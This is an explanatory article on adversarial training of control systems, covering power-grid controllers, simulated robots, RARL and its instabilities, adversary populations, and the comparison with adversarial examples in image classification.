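# Training physical systems against adversarial agents, beyond robotics

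## What does it mean to train a system against an opposing agent?

Adversarial training of control systems is a machine-learning method in which the system trains against a second agent that is rewarded whenever the system does badly. The second agent learns to produce the situations the system handles worst, and the system learns to cope with them. Researchers developed the modern form of the method on simulated robots and have since tried it on cars, aircraft, power grids, computer networks and game-playing programs.

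*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tests controllers that had done well in Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition for software that operates simulated grids. At each step, which represents five minutes, the controller receives data on how the lines connect, what the generators produce, what customers consume and how much power each line carries. It can then reroute lines inside a substation or change a generator's output. It earns a positive score for each step of normal operation, higher when the grid wastes less energy, and zero for a blackout. Pan and colleagues added a second agent that could disconnect lines and whose score was the negative of the controller's. Without interference, one competition winner kept the grid running for all 864 steps of a scenario, or three days. Under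 random line cuts it lasted 104 steps on average, a little under nine hours. When the second agent had trained against this controller and chose the cuts, the controller lasted 7 steps.

A controller's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, and today it is usually a neural network. Such policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to collect more reward. The goal is to maximize the expected total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) writes this total as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent may fail thousands of times before it succeeds,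 so it usually learns in a simulator. The difference between the simulator and the real system, called the simulation gap, can make a policy that works in the simulator fail on the real system.

The grid controller is the defender, the system being trained, tested or attacked. Some papers call it the protagonist and others the victim. The line-cutting agent is the adversary. It controls some part of the defender's surroundings and earns reward when the defender does badly. Minimax training teaches the defender to do as well as possible against whichever adversary hurts it most.

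The limits on what the adversary may do make up its budget. Pan and colleagues allowed one cut every 50 steps, on about a sixth of the lines, and struck from the list any line whose loss blacks out the grid at once. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe the tighter limits of the competition's own opponent, which could cut one of ten lines, for four hours, at most once a day. One line at a time matches the N-1 rule, by which grid operators have planned for decades: the grid must keep running after the loss of any single line or power plant. An opponent free to cut a line at every step would, they argue, pose a problem far from reality and probably impossible to solve. (Theirs was not an adversary in the full sense, because it learned nothing. It picked its moment at random and favoured heavily loaded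 lines.)

The same trade-off appears beyond grids. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that disturbances compound over an episode, so an adversary with too much power can make the task unsolvable and leave the defender nothing to learn from, while one with too little produces no useful robustness. Any claim that a system is robust therefore holds only within some attack budget, and experiments with different budgets may not be comparable.

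### Why ordinary experience is not enough

A system can score well on average and still occasionally fail disastrously, and ordinary testing is bad at revealing this. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) explains that a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a system fails in fewer than a fraction ε of its episodes. Its example is a car maker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive the car at least that far before it could know that the car was worth deploying.

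Experiments at the AI company DeepMind included a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester needs roughly 330,000 random trials, more than were used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. A tester who stopped at 10,000 would most likely see none.

Rarity also gets in the way of learning. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, trace the trouble to the way a learning algorithm decides how to adjust the network: it averages over a batch of samples. If only a fraction ρ of driving situations is safety-critical, the others add noise to that average and almost nothing else. Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate with one that keeps only the critical samples, and show that

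variance of the usual estimate ≥ (1/ρ) × variance of the critical-only estimate.

When ρ is one in a million, the usual estimate is at least a million times noisier. That factor assumes that a sample contributes about as much whether or not the situation is critical, which Liu and Feng defend mainly for the early stages of training. Without this assumption, the usual estimate is still at least as noisy as the alternative. Crashes alone are poor training data, because the network also needs near misses to learn what works. Liu and Feng see the same difficulty in aerospace and medical diagnosis.

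One simple remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings, such as friction, mass or sensor noise, at random during training so that the policy cannot depend on one particular value. It is widely used and often helps, but it does not target the defender's weak points. If a failure requires six independent settings each to fall in the worst tenth of its range, uniform sampling produces that combination once in a million episodes on average. Random sampling is even less likely to produce structured environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a navigation task in which randomly placed blocks seldom line up into walls, so an agent trained on them does not learn to get through a maze. The difference between the grid controller's 104 steps under random cuts and its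 7 under learned ones gives some idea of how much random variation can miss.

### Training, testing and attacking

An adversary that finds failures quickly can be used to train a system, test it, or attack it. Papers often report more than one of these uses, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

In training, the defender updates its policy using the cases the adversary produces. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots to move while an adversary pushed them. The relevant evidence is a comparison between a defender trained this way and one trained without the adversary.

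In testing, the defender does not change. Uesato and colleagues wanted to find starting positions from which their humanoid would fall, but the finished humanoid fell too rarely for an adversary to learn from it. They instead trained a network to predict falls from the records of earlier versions, which fell more often. The tester then drew many starting positions, ran the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The median search took 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For a simulated racing car, the search took 198 times fewer. The method depends on the finished system failing in ways that resemble its predecessors' failures, so it could miss a new kind of failure.

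Testing can also estimate how often a system would fail in ordinary use. The tester samples dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur, then weights each failure by the ratio of the case's natural frequency to its frequency in the test. The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses rare-event methods to estimate the probability that a complete driving system's safety measure drops below a threshold in standard traffic. It estimates a probability instead of proving correctness because "correct" is hard to define on the road. For example, a car may be right to break the law by running a red light to escape an out-of-control truck.

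An attacker needs only one failure that it can cause on demand, however rarely the system fails otherwise. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attack: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Attackers usually also try to keep the disturbance hard to notice, and some act earlier, by corrupting the training. The seven-step blackout was the result of an attack, and it shows that the controller had a serious weakness. It doesn't show whether training against the same adversary would remove that weakness, which Pan and colleagues tested in a separate experiment, or how often storms or worn equipment would take out the same lines.

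Fields differ in how much they use adversaries for testing and how much for training. Researchers who study game-playing programs mostly attack defenders that have already been trained, and sometimes retrain them to see whether that removes the weakness. Driving researchers use adversaries for both training and testing. Aviation researchers mainly use them for testing, especially to search for encounters that defeat a collision-avoidance system. In power-grid studies, researchers attack controllers and then train them. In computer security, automated attackers are mainly used to test networks, though researchers also train automated network defenders against them. Judging whether any of this training worked requires another test, ideally with an adversary that the defender never faced in training.

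### What an adversary can control

Experiments differ as much in what the adversary can touch as in how hard it can push.

- Forces on the system. The adversary of Pinto and colleagues pushes on both feet of a simulated two-legged walker, or on the middle of a pendulum that the defender is trying to balance.
- Sensor readings. The adversary changes what the defender observes and leaves the world as it was. A sticker on a road sign can do this to a car, and false measurements can do it to the software that steadies a grid's frequency.
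- The defender's actions. In an example from Schott and colleagues, a car decides to steer at an angle α, and the wheels turn to α + ε.
- The layout of the environment. Dennis and colleagues let the adversary place the obstacles and the goal. Cutting a power line is a change of this sort too, since it alters the network on which the defender has to work.
- The behaviour of other agents. Surrounding vehicles speed up just as the defender changes lanes, or an opponent in a game plays moves that the defender handles badly.

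False sensor readings differ from other kinds of interference because, as Schott and colleagues note, they alter the course of events only if they change what the defender decides. A shove, a severed line or a car that suddenly accelerates changes what happens next whatever the defender decides. A policy that ignores small sensor errors may therefore still fail on ice, so robustness to one kind of interference does not imply robustness to another.

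The adversary does not have to obey the defender's limits. Pinto and colleagues note that in a simulator it can have "super-powers", such as changing friction or mass in the middle of a run. They also argue that learning to withstand a wide range of forces may be enough to help a robot withstand simulator errors that nobody thought to list, because extra friction in the real world, for example, acts like an additional force against the direction of motion. This argument is plausible for machines with legs or wheels, but it applies less easily to a computer network, where the unforeseen event may be a new kind of message that has no obvious similarity to a physical force.

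### Where the idea comes from

Planning against a hostile opponent is much older than neural networks. In the mid-twentieth century, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad and needs no probabilities. Dennis and colleagues match present-day training methods to classical rules for decisions under ignorance. Domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely, and minimax training corresponds to Wald's rule. Training on regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the defender's own, follows a proposal by Leonard Savage.

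Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied opponents in continuous motion. In his "homicidal chauffeur" problem, from a 1951 report, the driver of a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a slow but nimble pedestrian. The task is to work out when the driver can always catch the pedestrian and when the pedestrian can escape for ever. Problems like this, in which differential equations govern how the players move, became known as differential games. Some served as unclassified stand-ins for missile defence.

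Control engineers developed a related idea in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In H-infinity control, the designer assumes the worst disturbance of a given size and computes a controller with guaranteed performance against it. The calculation needs a reasonably good mathematical model of the system, and it works poorly with hard limits, such as a motor's maximum power. In computer vision, engineers use hard-example mining, which means collecting the images that a detector gets wrong and training it further on those. Pinto and colleagues name H-infinity control and hard-example mining as precursors of their method.

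In 2017 they had a neural network learn the worst disturbance while the defender trained, instead of calculating it as a control engineer would. With a simulator, nobody has to solve the system's equations or list in advance everything that might go wrong, so the approach is conceivable for traffic or a national grid. Unlike the calculation, however, it does not guarantee that the defender can withstand the worst possible disturbance. The learned adversary supplies only the worst one it found, and the defender may still fail against one it missed.

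## How does the training loop work, and why is it unstable?

Researchers usually model adversarial training as a two-player zero-sum Markov game. At each time step, both agents observe the state of the system, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot. The defender chooses an action, the adversary chooses a disturbance, and the simulator computes the next state and a reward r. The defender receives r and the adversary receives −r, which makes the game zero-sum. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the two agents' choices.

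Write θ for the numbers that define the defender's neural network and φ for those that define the adversary's. The defender's return, R(θ, φ), is its discounted total reward averaged over everything random in an episode. Minimax training tries to solve

max over θ of min over φ of R(θ, φ).

The inner minimum is the return a defender gets against its worst adversary. The outer maximum selects the defender with the highest such return. If a defender's worst return is 500, it averages at least 500 against every adversary within the budget, but only if training has found the true minimum.

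*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that a game with finitely many states and actions has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies at which neither agent can gain by changing only its own. Small games can be solved with exact methods such as minimax-Q, which keeps a table of values for every combination of state, action and disturbance, and corrects it after each step. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the proof that the table converges to the right values relies on a contraction property, meaning that the underlying update always brings two candidate tables closer together. Pinto and colleagues rejected exact methods for their robots because the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible actions, and a force can take any value in a range.

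### Taking turns

Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), lets the two agents improve in alternation:

1. Give both networks random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run both policies together for a batch of episodes, and use the defender's observations, actions and rewards to improve the defender. Repeat for a set number of updates.
3. Freeze the defender. Run new episodes and improve the adversary in the same way, using the negative of the defender's reward.
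4. Go back to step 2, and continue until the policies stop changing or the training budget runs out.

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can carry out the updates. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can move a policy, and gave each agent a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The adversary has to keep learning because a defender that always faces the same disturbances can learn to cancel them. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternating training to small aircraft.

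Pinto and colleagues justify the method by a link to conditional value at risk, a measure that financial firms also use for bad outcomes. Suppose an engineer runs one policy in many versions of a simulator, with different masses and friction, and records the average return ρ in each. Ordinary training across these versions maximizes the mean of ρ. Conditional value at risk looks only at the bad tail:

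E[ρ | ρ ≤ Q(α)],

where Q(α) is the return below which a fraction α of the versions fall. With α = 0.1, the policy trains for the worst tenth.

An earlier method, *EPOpt* (2016), does this directly by sampling many simulator settings and training on the episodes with the lowest returns. When training narrowed from the worst 30% of episodes to the worst 5%, the mean return fell from 3,121 to 2,889, but the standard deviation fell from 706 to 502 and the tenth-percentile return rose from 1,635 to 2,633.

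RARL has no percentile α. Instead, the adversary pushes episodes toward the worst outcomes, and the limit on its force takes the place of α. With zero force, RARL is ordinary training. Raising the limit means training on worse outcomes, until the task becomes impossible. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces also skew the sampling and make learning unstable. The comparison is useful as intuition, but no formula converts a force into a percentile, and a percentile needs a stated distribution of conditions, which RARL was meant to do without.

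### What the first experiments found

The experiments used five standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone, each from a different random start. The table gives the return of the best policy from each method, tested without an adversary.

| Task | Where the adversary pushed | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
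| InvertedPendulum | middle of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | the foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy was 7% better on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2d, and about 1% worse on Swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL did better on all four harder tasks. On Hopper in particular, its results also varied much less between runs. Much of RARL's benefit without disturbances therefore came from training failing less often.

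Pinto and colleagues then froze the policies and trained an adversary against them. The RARL policies held up better than those trained with TRPO alone, as expected, since they had trained against the same kind of push. The tests with changed physics are more informative because no policy had trained for them. Each policy had learned with one body mass and one friction value, and the tests varied either or both. The TRPO policies deteriorated sharply as friction moved away from its training value, while the RARL policies kept more of their return. RARL did better for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. This supports the argument that forces can stand in for modelling errors, although all the training and testing took place in simulation.

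The adversary sometimes learned more effective pushes than a person would first guess. When the pendulum's cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. To keep the pole up, the defender had to speed up further, which could take the cart off the end of its track. If the push had come the other way, the defender could have recovered by slowing down.

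### A worked example

A one-step problem shows how an adversary changes the best policy. It is easier here to count costs than rewards, so the defender minimizes and the adversary maximizes. A system starts at x = 1 and should end near 0. The defender picks a control u, the adversary picks a disturbance w, and the cost is

(x + u + w)² + u² − g·w².

The first term measures how far the system ends from its target, the second penalizes the defender's effort, and the third penalizes the adversary's force with weight g. Researchers often use such a penalty instead of a hard limit on the adversary because it makes the mathematics easier. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022), for example, starts with a cap on the disturbance's average power and first solves a version with a penalty.

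Without an adversary, the cost is (1 + u)² + u². The best control is u = −1/2, which brings the system halfway to the target at a cost of 0.50.

With an adversary and g above 1, the most harmful disturbance for a given u is w = (1 + u)/(g − 1). Putting this back into the cost gives

k(1 + u)² + u², where k = g/(g − 1),

and the control that minimizes it is u = −k/(1 + k).

At g = 2, k is also 2 and the best control is u = −2/3. The defender uses more control than before to leave the adversary less to exploit. Its worst-case cost is 0.67, compared with 0.75 for a defender that stays at −1/2, but its cost with no disturbance is 0.56 instead of 0.50.

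As g falls towards 1, the penalty on disturbances shrinks and the defender becomes more cautious. The best control approaches −1, and the undisturbed cost approaches 1.00, twice its minimum. Below g = 1, an extra unit of force eventually adds more to the cost than to the adversary's penalty, so the adversary can raise the cost without limit by pushing harder, whatever control the defender chooses. A neural network trained in such a game would have no solution to converge to.

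### Why taking turns can fail

The same example shows that alternating updates can fail even when a good solution exists. Suppose each agent, on its turn, moves all the way to its best reply. The defender's best reply to a fixed w is u = −(1 + w)/2. At g = 2, starting from u = −0.5, the defender's successive choices of −0.75, −0.625 and −0.6875 approach the correct value of −2/3.

Training is unstable here because each agent responds perfectly to its opponent's last move. At g = 1.5, the correct control is −0.75, but the agents cycle forever without reaching it. The adversary answers −0.5 with w = 1, the defender moves to −1, the adversary drops to w = 0, and the defender returns to −0.5. At g = 1.25, the game has an equilibrium at about −0.83, but the defender's choices swing more widely each time, from −0.5 to −1.5, 0.5 and then −3.5.

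Training is more stable if the adversary finds its best reply each time and the defender then takes only a small step down the slope of the cost. At g = 1.25, with steps of 0.05 times the slope, the defender goes from −0.5 to −0.70, −0.78 and −0.81, and settles at the equilibrium.

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found the same kind of trouble in linear-quadratic control. Here the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the control and the disturbance, and the costs are squares, as in the example above. These problems are among the simplest in control engineering, and their exact solutions have long been known. They run over many steps, so the defender also has to keep the system stable, meaning that deviations die out over time.

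One of Zhang and colleagues' systems has a single state, x, which grows 2.7-fold at each time step if neither agent acts. A starting controller of u = 4.6x looks reasonable because, without an adversary, it cuts any deviation to 63% of its size at each time step. When they froze this controller and let the adversary improve, the adversary's policy moved straight into the region where the system is unstable, even when its updates were tiny. No finite best attack exists against this controller.

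They then started with a stronger controller, u = 6.6x, which can withstand the worst attack. The system remained stable under the adversary's best reply, w ≈ 2.56x. But when they froze that adversary and let the defender improve, the defender made the system unstable. This happened because the objective penalizes the adversary for disturbances and counts that penalty as a gain for the defender. The frozen adversary incurs a penalty of about 13.6x² per step whatever the defender does. If the defender relaxes its control to u = 3x, its own penalty is only 10x², so it has a net gain for as long as the deviation lasts. It therefore does best against this frozen adversary by barely correcting the system, a policy that would be useless to a real operator.

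Zhang and colleagues proved that a double loop avoids both failures in linear-quadratic problems. For each small step the defender takes, the adversary trains until it reaches its best reply. The starting controller must also be robustly stabilizing, meaning it keeps the system stable under the worst attack. Every later controller is then robustly stabilizing too, and the defender converges to the equilibrium.

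If the starting controller is too weak, a preliminary stage can strengthen it by reducing how much it amplifies disturbances in the worst case, the quantity that H-infinity control limits. After this stage, the weak controller from the first example reached the equilibrium even when both agents updated at the same time. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) reaches a similar result when one agent updates first and the other responds.

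These proofs need linear dynamics, and the preliminary stage needs a way to measure amplification. A neural network that controls a complicated simulator may not meet either condition. The proofs also require the players' rewards to be exact opposites. Mazumdar and colleagues (2019) studied games without that restriction in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*. They generated many games in which the players' policies cycled endlessly, and even the average of those policies over time did not converge to the equilibrium.

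### Overfitting to one adversary

Even when training stabilizes, it can produce a fragile defender. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the adversary always blows from the north at a certain spot, the robot learns to lean north there. It never learns that the wind might come from the south, and it may lean and fall when there is no wind. Adding random noise to the adversary's choices hardly helps. With a little noise the robot can still compensate, and with a lot it learns that gusts cancel out on average.

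The difficulty comes from the equilibrium, which may require agents to randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to some reply, so the only safe strategy is to choose at random. The general minimax problem allows each agent to draw its policy at random from a set, but RARL trains a single policy for each agent. Whether this matters depends on what the adversary knows. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a fixed rule is enough for the defender if the adversary can pick a separate disturbance for each action the defender might take, but the defender may have to randomize if the adversary must pick one disturbance for the state as a whole.

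Vinitsky and colleagues tested for overfitting by swapping adversaries between training runs. Each defender did well against the adversary it had trained with and very badly against those from other runs, even though all the adversaries had the same budget. The return at the end of training had looked good but was misleading.

They addressed this by training each defender against several adversaries that start from different random parameters. The program picks one adversary at random for each episode. If the defender specializes too much in beating one, another can learn to exploit that. Defenders trained against three adversaries still performed well after the swap.

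To check that these adversaries weren't simply weaker, Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the defenders on robots whose body parts had unfamiliar combinations of friction. The adversaries had only interfered with the defender's actions, so this was a new kind of difficulty. The table shows average returns over ten training runs. For comparison, it includes domain randomization over the same range of masses and friction values they used to build these tests.

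| Task | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

The population made a large difference on Hopper, a moderate one on HalfCheetah and almost none on Ant. In a separate test with a single mass and friction setting for the whole robot, training with one adversary left Hopper 7% worse than training with none. This conflicts with the original RARL results. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto and colleagues got more from one adversary because Pinto's group had chosen by hand where it could push.

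Domain randomization was the most robust method on Hopper and Ant but did badly on HalfCheetah, where the policy specialized in low friction and handled other conditions poorly. With a better range of friction values, it was the most robust method there too. So an engineer who knows what is likely to vary, and by how much, may do as well without an adversary. The case for adversarial training is stronger when nobody can specify a good range.

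On Hopper, robustness rose with the number of adversaries up to three, then roughly declined. Every run used the same total amount of training, so each adversary in a larger population got less practice, and the defender may have been learning to beat poorly trained opponents. Vinitsky and colleagues did not confirm this explanation, and they say they have no compelling theory of why populations help.

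### Concentrating on the worst few

When adversaries are picked at random, the defender does much of its training against opponents it already beats. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) presents ROLAH, a method that keeps ten adversaries but trains the defender against only three at a time, so that easy opponents don't dilute the training. At each stage, ROLAH updates the three adversaries that hurt the defender most, ranks all ten again, and trains the defender to maximize its average return against the three most harmful in the new ranking. Averaging over three keeps one unusual adversary from dominating the training.

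Dong and colleagues show that, if the defender always faced the worst member of the herd, the ideal solution would be the same with ten adversaries as with one. A herd then helps by making the worst adversary easier to find, because ten searches are less likely than one to all get stuck on poor attacks. They also argue that a fairly small herd is enough for a good approximation. Their experiments are better evidence for this than their main theorem, which supports it only weakly because it sets a lower limit on the size of the herd but no upper limit.

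Dong and colleagues froze each finished defender and trained new adversaries to minimize its return, with ten random starts. On a normalized scale where higher is better, defenders on Hopper scored 0.42 after ordinary training, 0.54 after RARL, 0.70 after training against a randomly sampled population and 0.84 after ROLAH. On HalfCheetah, the scores were 0.16, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.52, in the same order. On Walker2d, ROLAH scored 0.68, while the other three methods scored between 0.34 and 0.36. Without any disturbance, training against the random population scored 0.43 on Walker2d, compared with 0.85 for ordinary training.

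A further Hopper experiment supports leaving most of the herd unchanged in each round. When Dong and colleagues updated all ten adversaries every round, the score against a new adversary fell from 0.84 to 0.63. The resulting defender also failed against the worst adversary from its own training.

ROLAH's advantage depended partly on the learning algorithm. These results came from TRPO. When Dong and colleagues switched to proximal policy optimization, a simpler and more widely used relative, RARL scored 0.88 and ROLAH 0.87 on Hopper against a new adversary. ROLAH still led RARL on HalfCheetah, by 0.51 to 0.24, and on Walker2d, by 0.71 to 0.51, but its scores on these two tasks varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.37.

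### When the adversary learns too fast

Knocking a robot over is easier than keeping it upright. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) argues that in systems that are hard to stabilize, the adversary therefore becomes strong before the defender has learned a stable policy. Most episodes then end in failure and give the defender few examples of how to succeed. The defender can end up less robust than if it had trained without an adversary.

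The adversary can also be too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, describes adversaries that stop improving, so the defender overfits to weak attacks. It proposes giving the adversary its own reward for causing safety failures. This makes the adversary's task clearer, but the game is no longer zero-sum, so the convergence proofs for zero-sum games no longer apply.

Other researchers have tried to stabilize the training itself. Each policy's updates are guided by a critic, a network that estimates future reward. These estimates are unreliable because both policies keep changing. *UACER* (2025) trains several critics in parallel and accounts for the uncertainty in their estimates.

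Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, change what the adversary is trying to achieve. An adversary that only maximizes the defender's cost has every reason to push as hard as the rules allow. A price on force, such as g in the worked example, restrains it, but somebody has to choose the price. Their method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), uses a ratio instead:

(total cost to the defender) / (total squared force).

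In practice, the agents train on the logarithm of this ratio, so the adversary gains from a harder push only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared force. The defender still tries to lower its cost. Lee and Lee add 1 to each of the two totals that scale the updates, to keep the updates from exploding when a total is near zero.

In the worked example, with no penalty on force and the defender held at u = −1/2, an adversary that maximizes the cost function pushes without limit, while one that follows Lee and Lee's update rule settles at a push of about 0.62.

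The CoDRA experiments used two balancing tasks, with 20 training runs per method. In the harder task, a cart balances two poles joined end to end, and the episode ends with a penalty if they fall. With no disturbance, CoDRA's average cost was 0.08, about a thirteenth of the cost for domain randomization, the best of the five main alternatives. Under a steady sideways force of 4 units, CoDRA's cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL. Its poles fell in 8% of episodes, while the alternatives' poles fell in 54% to 100%. At 6 units, above the adversary's training limit of 5, CoDRA's poles fell in 78% of episodes, so its lead was small.

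CoDRA also had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of pole masses. The exception was a light lower pole with a heavy upper one, where its cost was 6.17 and the best method's was 1.65. Lee and Lee also trained a defender under random forces instead of against a learning adversary. This was often the best alternative to CoDRA, but under a force of 2 units its cost was 2.54, compared with 0.62 for CoDRA. Averaged over all mass combinations, the difference between the two was too small to be statistically reliable. None of the tests used an adversary trained against the finished defender, so they show how well the policies handled unfamiliar conditions but not how they would perform in the worst case.

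With a single pole, CoDRA's advantage disappeared. Its cost without disturbance was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for RARL and 0.61 for ordinary training. Under the strongest force, it ranked third of six methods, again behind RARL and ordinary training, and domain randomization handled changes in mass better. Most of these differences were within the variation between training runs. A fall did not end the episode in this task, and ordinary training already recovered well from disturbances, so an unrestrained adversary did little damage that CoDRA could have prevented.

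## How does this relate to adversarial robustness in machine learning?

Researchers in image recognition also train against an adversary, but theirs alters pictures. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that a change too faint for a person to see could change the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph. In the best-known case, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the label changes from "panda" to "gibbon". Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

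Making one takes a single calculation. During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the algorithm works out how the loss would change with each of the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and works out how the loss would change with each pixel. Every pixel value then moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss:

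x′ = x + ε · sign(slope of the loss at x).

A small ε is enough because the changes add up across the whole input. A 224 by 224 pixel colour picture contains about 150,000 numbers. If the loss responded equally strongly to each, the aimed change would raise it nearly 400 times as much as random noise of the same size typically would, because most of the noise cancels out. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the weakness to networks responding nearly linearly to their inputs. One network in its tests misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

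### Training on the worst picture

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, L for the loss and E for the average over all pictures. The adversary adds to x a change δ from a set S of allowed changes. Usually S contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than ε. This is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest entry.

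The inner step looks for the worst change to one picture. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in S, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats. The outer step is an ordinary training update that uses the altered picture instead of the original.

The control version, max over θ of min over φ of R(θ, φ), has the same structure as Mądry and colleagues' formula, except that the maximum and minimum are swapped because a loss is a reward with its sign reversed. Both games are zero-sum. Mądry and colleagues trace their formula to Abraham Wald.

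Some of the failures are also similar. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on the one-calculation attack with a large ε became resistant to that attack but not to the repeated one, much as Vinitsky and colleagues' robots overfitted to a single adversary. Small networks trained against the repeated attack gave every picture the same label, although they could learn the task well without an adversary.

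The two formulas differ in the order of the maximum and the average. The control adversary must learn one policy, φ, for all episodes, and R is already an average over them, so the maximum is outside the average. The picture adversary chooses a new δ for each picture, so the maximum is inside. It therefore needs no network of its own and can run a new search before every small update of the defender. This resembles the double loop that Zhang, Hu and Başar proved stable for linear-quadratic problems.

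The search for an attack is also more dependable with pictures than with simulated robots. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points for each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but with similar losses, so one search was about as good as another. Dong and colleagues kept ten adversaries for their simulated robots because a single search could easily get stuck on a poor attack.

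The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, with ε set to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 3%. The adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack. The same design reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures after ordinary training. Accuracy was higher on handwritten digits, at 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest one.

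### Where the comparison breaks down

For images, a norm limits the adversary by measuring the size of its changes as a single number. No such number describes a severed power line or a car that pulls out of a side road. Even for images, requiring that number to be small may not be the right limit, since a slight rotation changes many pixels by a lot but barely affects a person's ability to recognize a photograph. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, say that the right set of changes depends on the application. In the board game Go, the adversary plays legal moves, so Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, had to define robustness in other ways, such as not making game-losing mistakes that a human would avoid.

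The limit on changes to pictures also keeps the correct label the same, since a person cannot see the change. Training therefore teaches a robust classifier to give the same answer to slightly different inputs. A controller often has to learn a new response instead. When another car cuts in, for example, the event is visible and legal, and the right action for the driver is different from what it was a second earlier.

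A controller's actions also affect the situations it faces later, whereas a classifier's mistake on one picture has no effect on the next. Suppose an adversary pushes a system away from its target by 0.01 at every step. If the system shrinks any deviation by 10% per step, it is never more than 0.1 from its target. If it enlarges deviations by 10% per step, it is 11.6 away after 50 steps. The same limit per step can therefore allow trivial or severe damage, depending on the system. An adversary can also gain by waiting for the right moment.

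Finally, the adversaries search in different ways. The image adversary can compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel at once. Most simulators of traffic or power grids don't supply gradients, and some events, such as cutting a power line, are all-or-nothing, so the adversary has to learn by trial and error. Tseng and colleagues' Go adversary could query the defender's network for its response to any position, but could not compute gradients through it.

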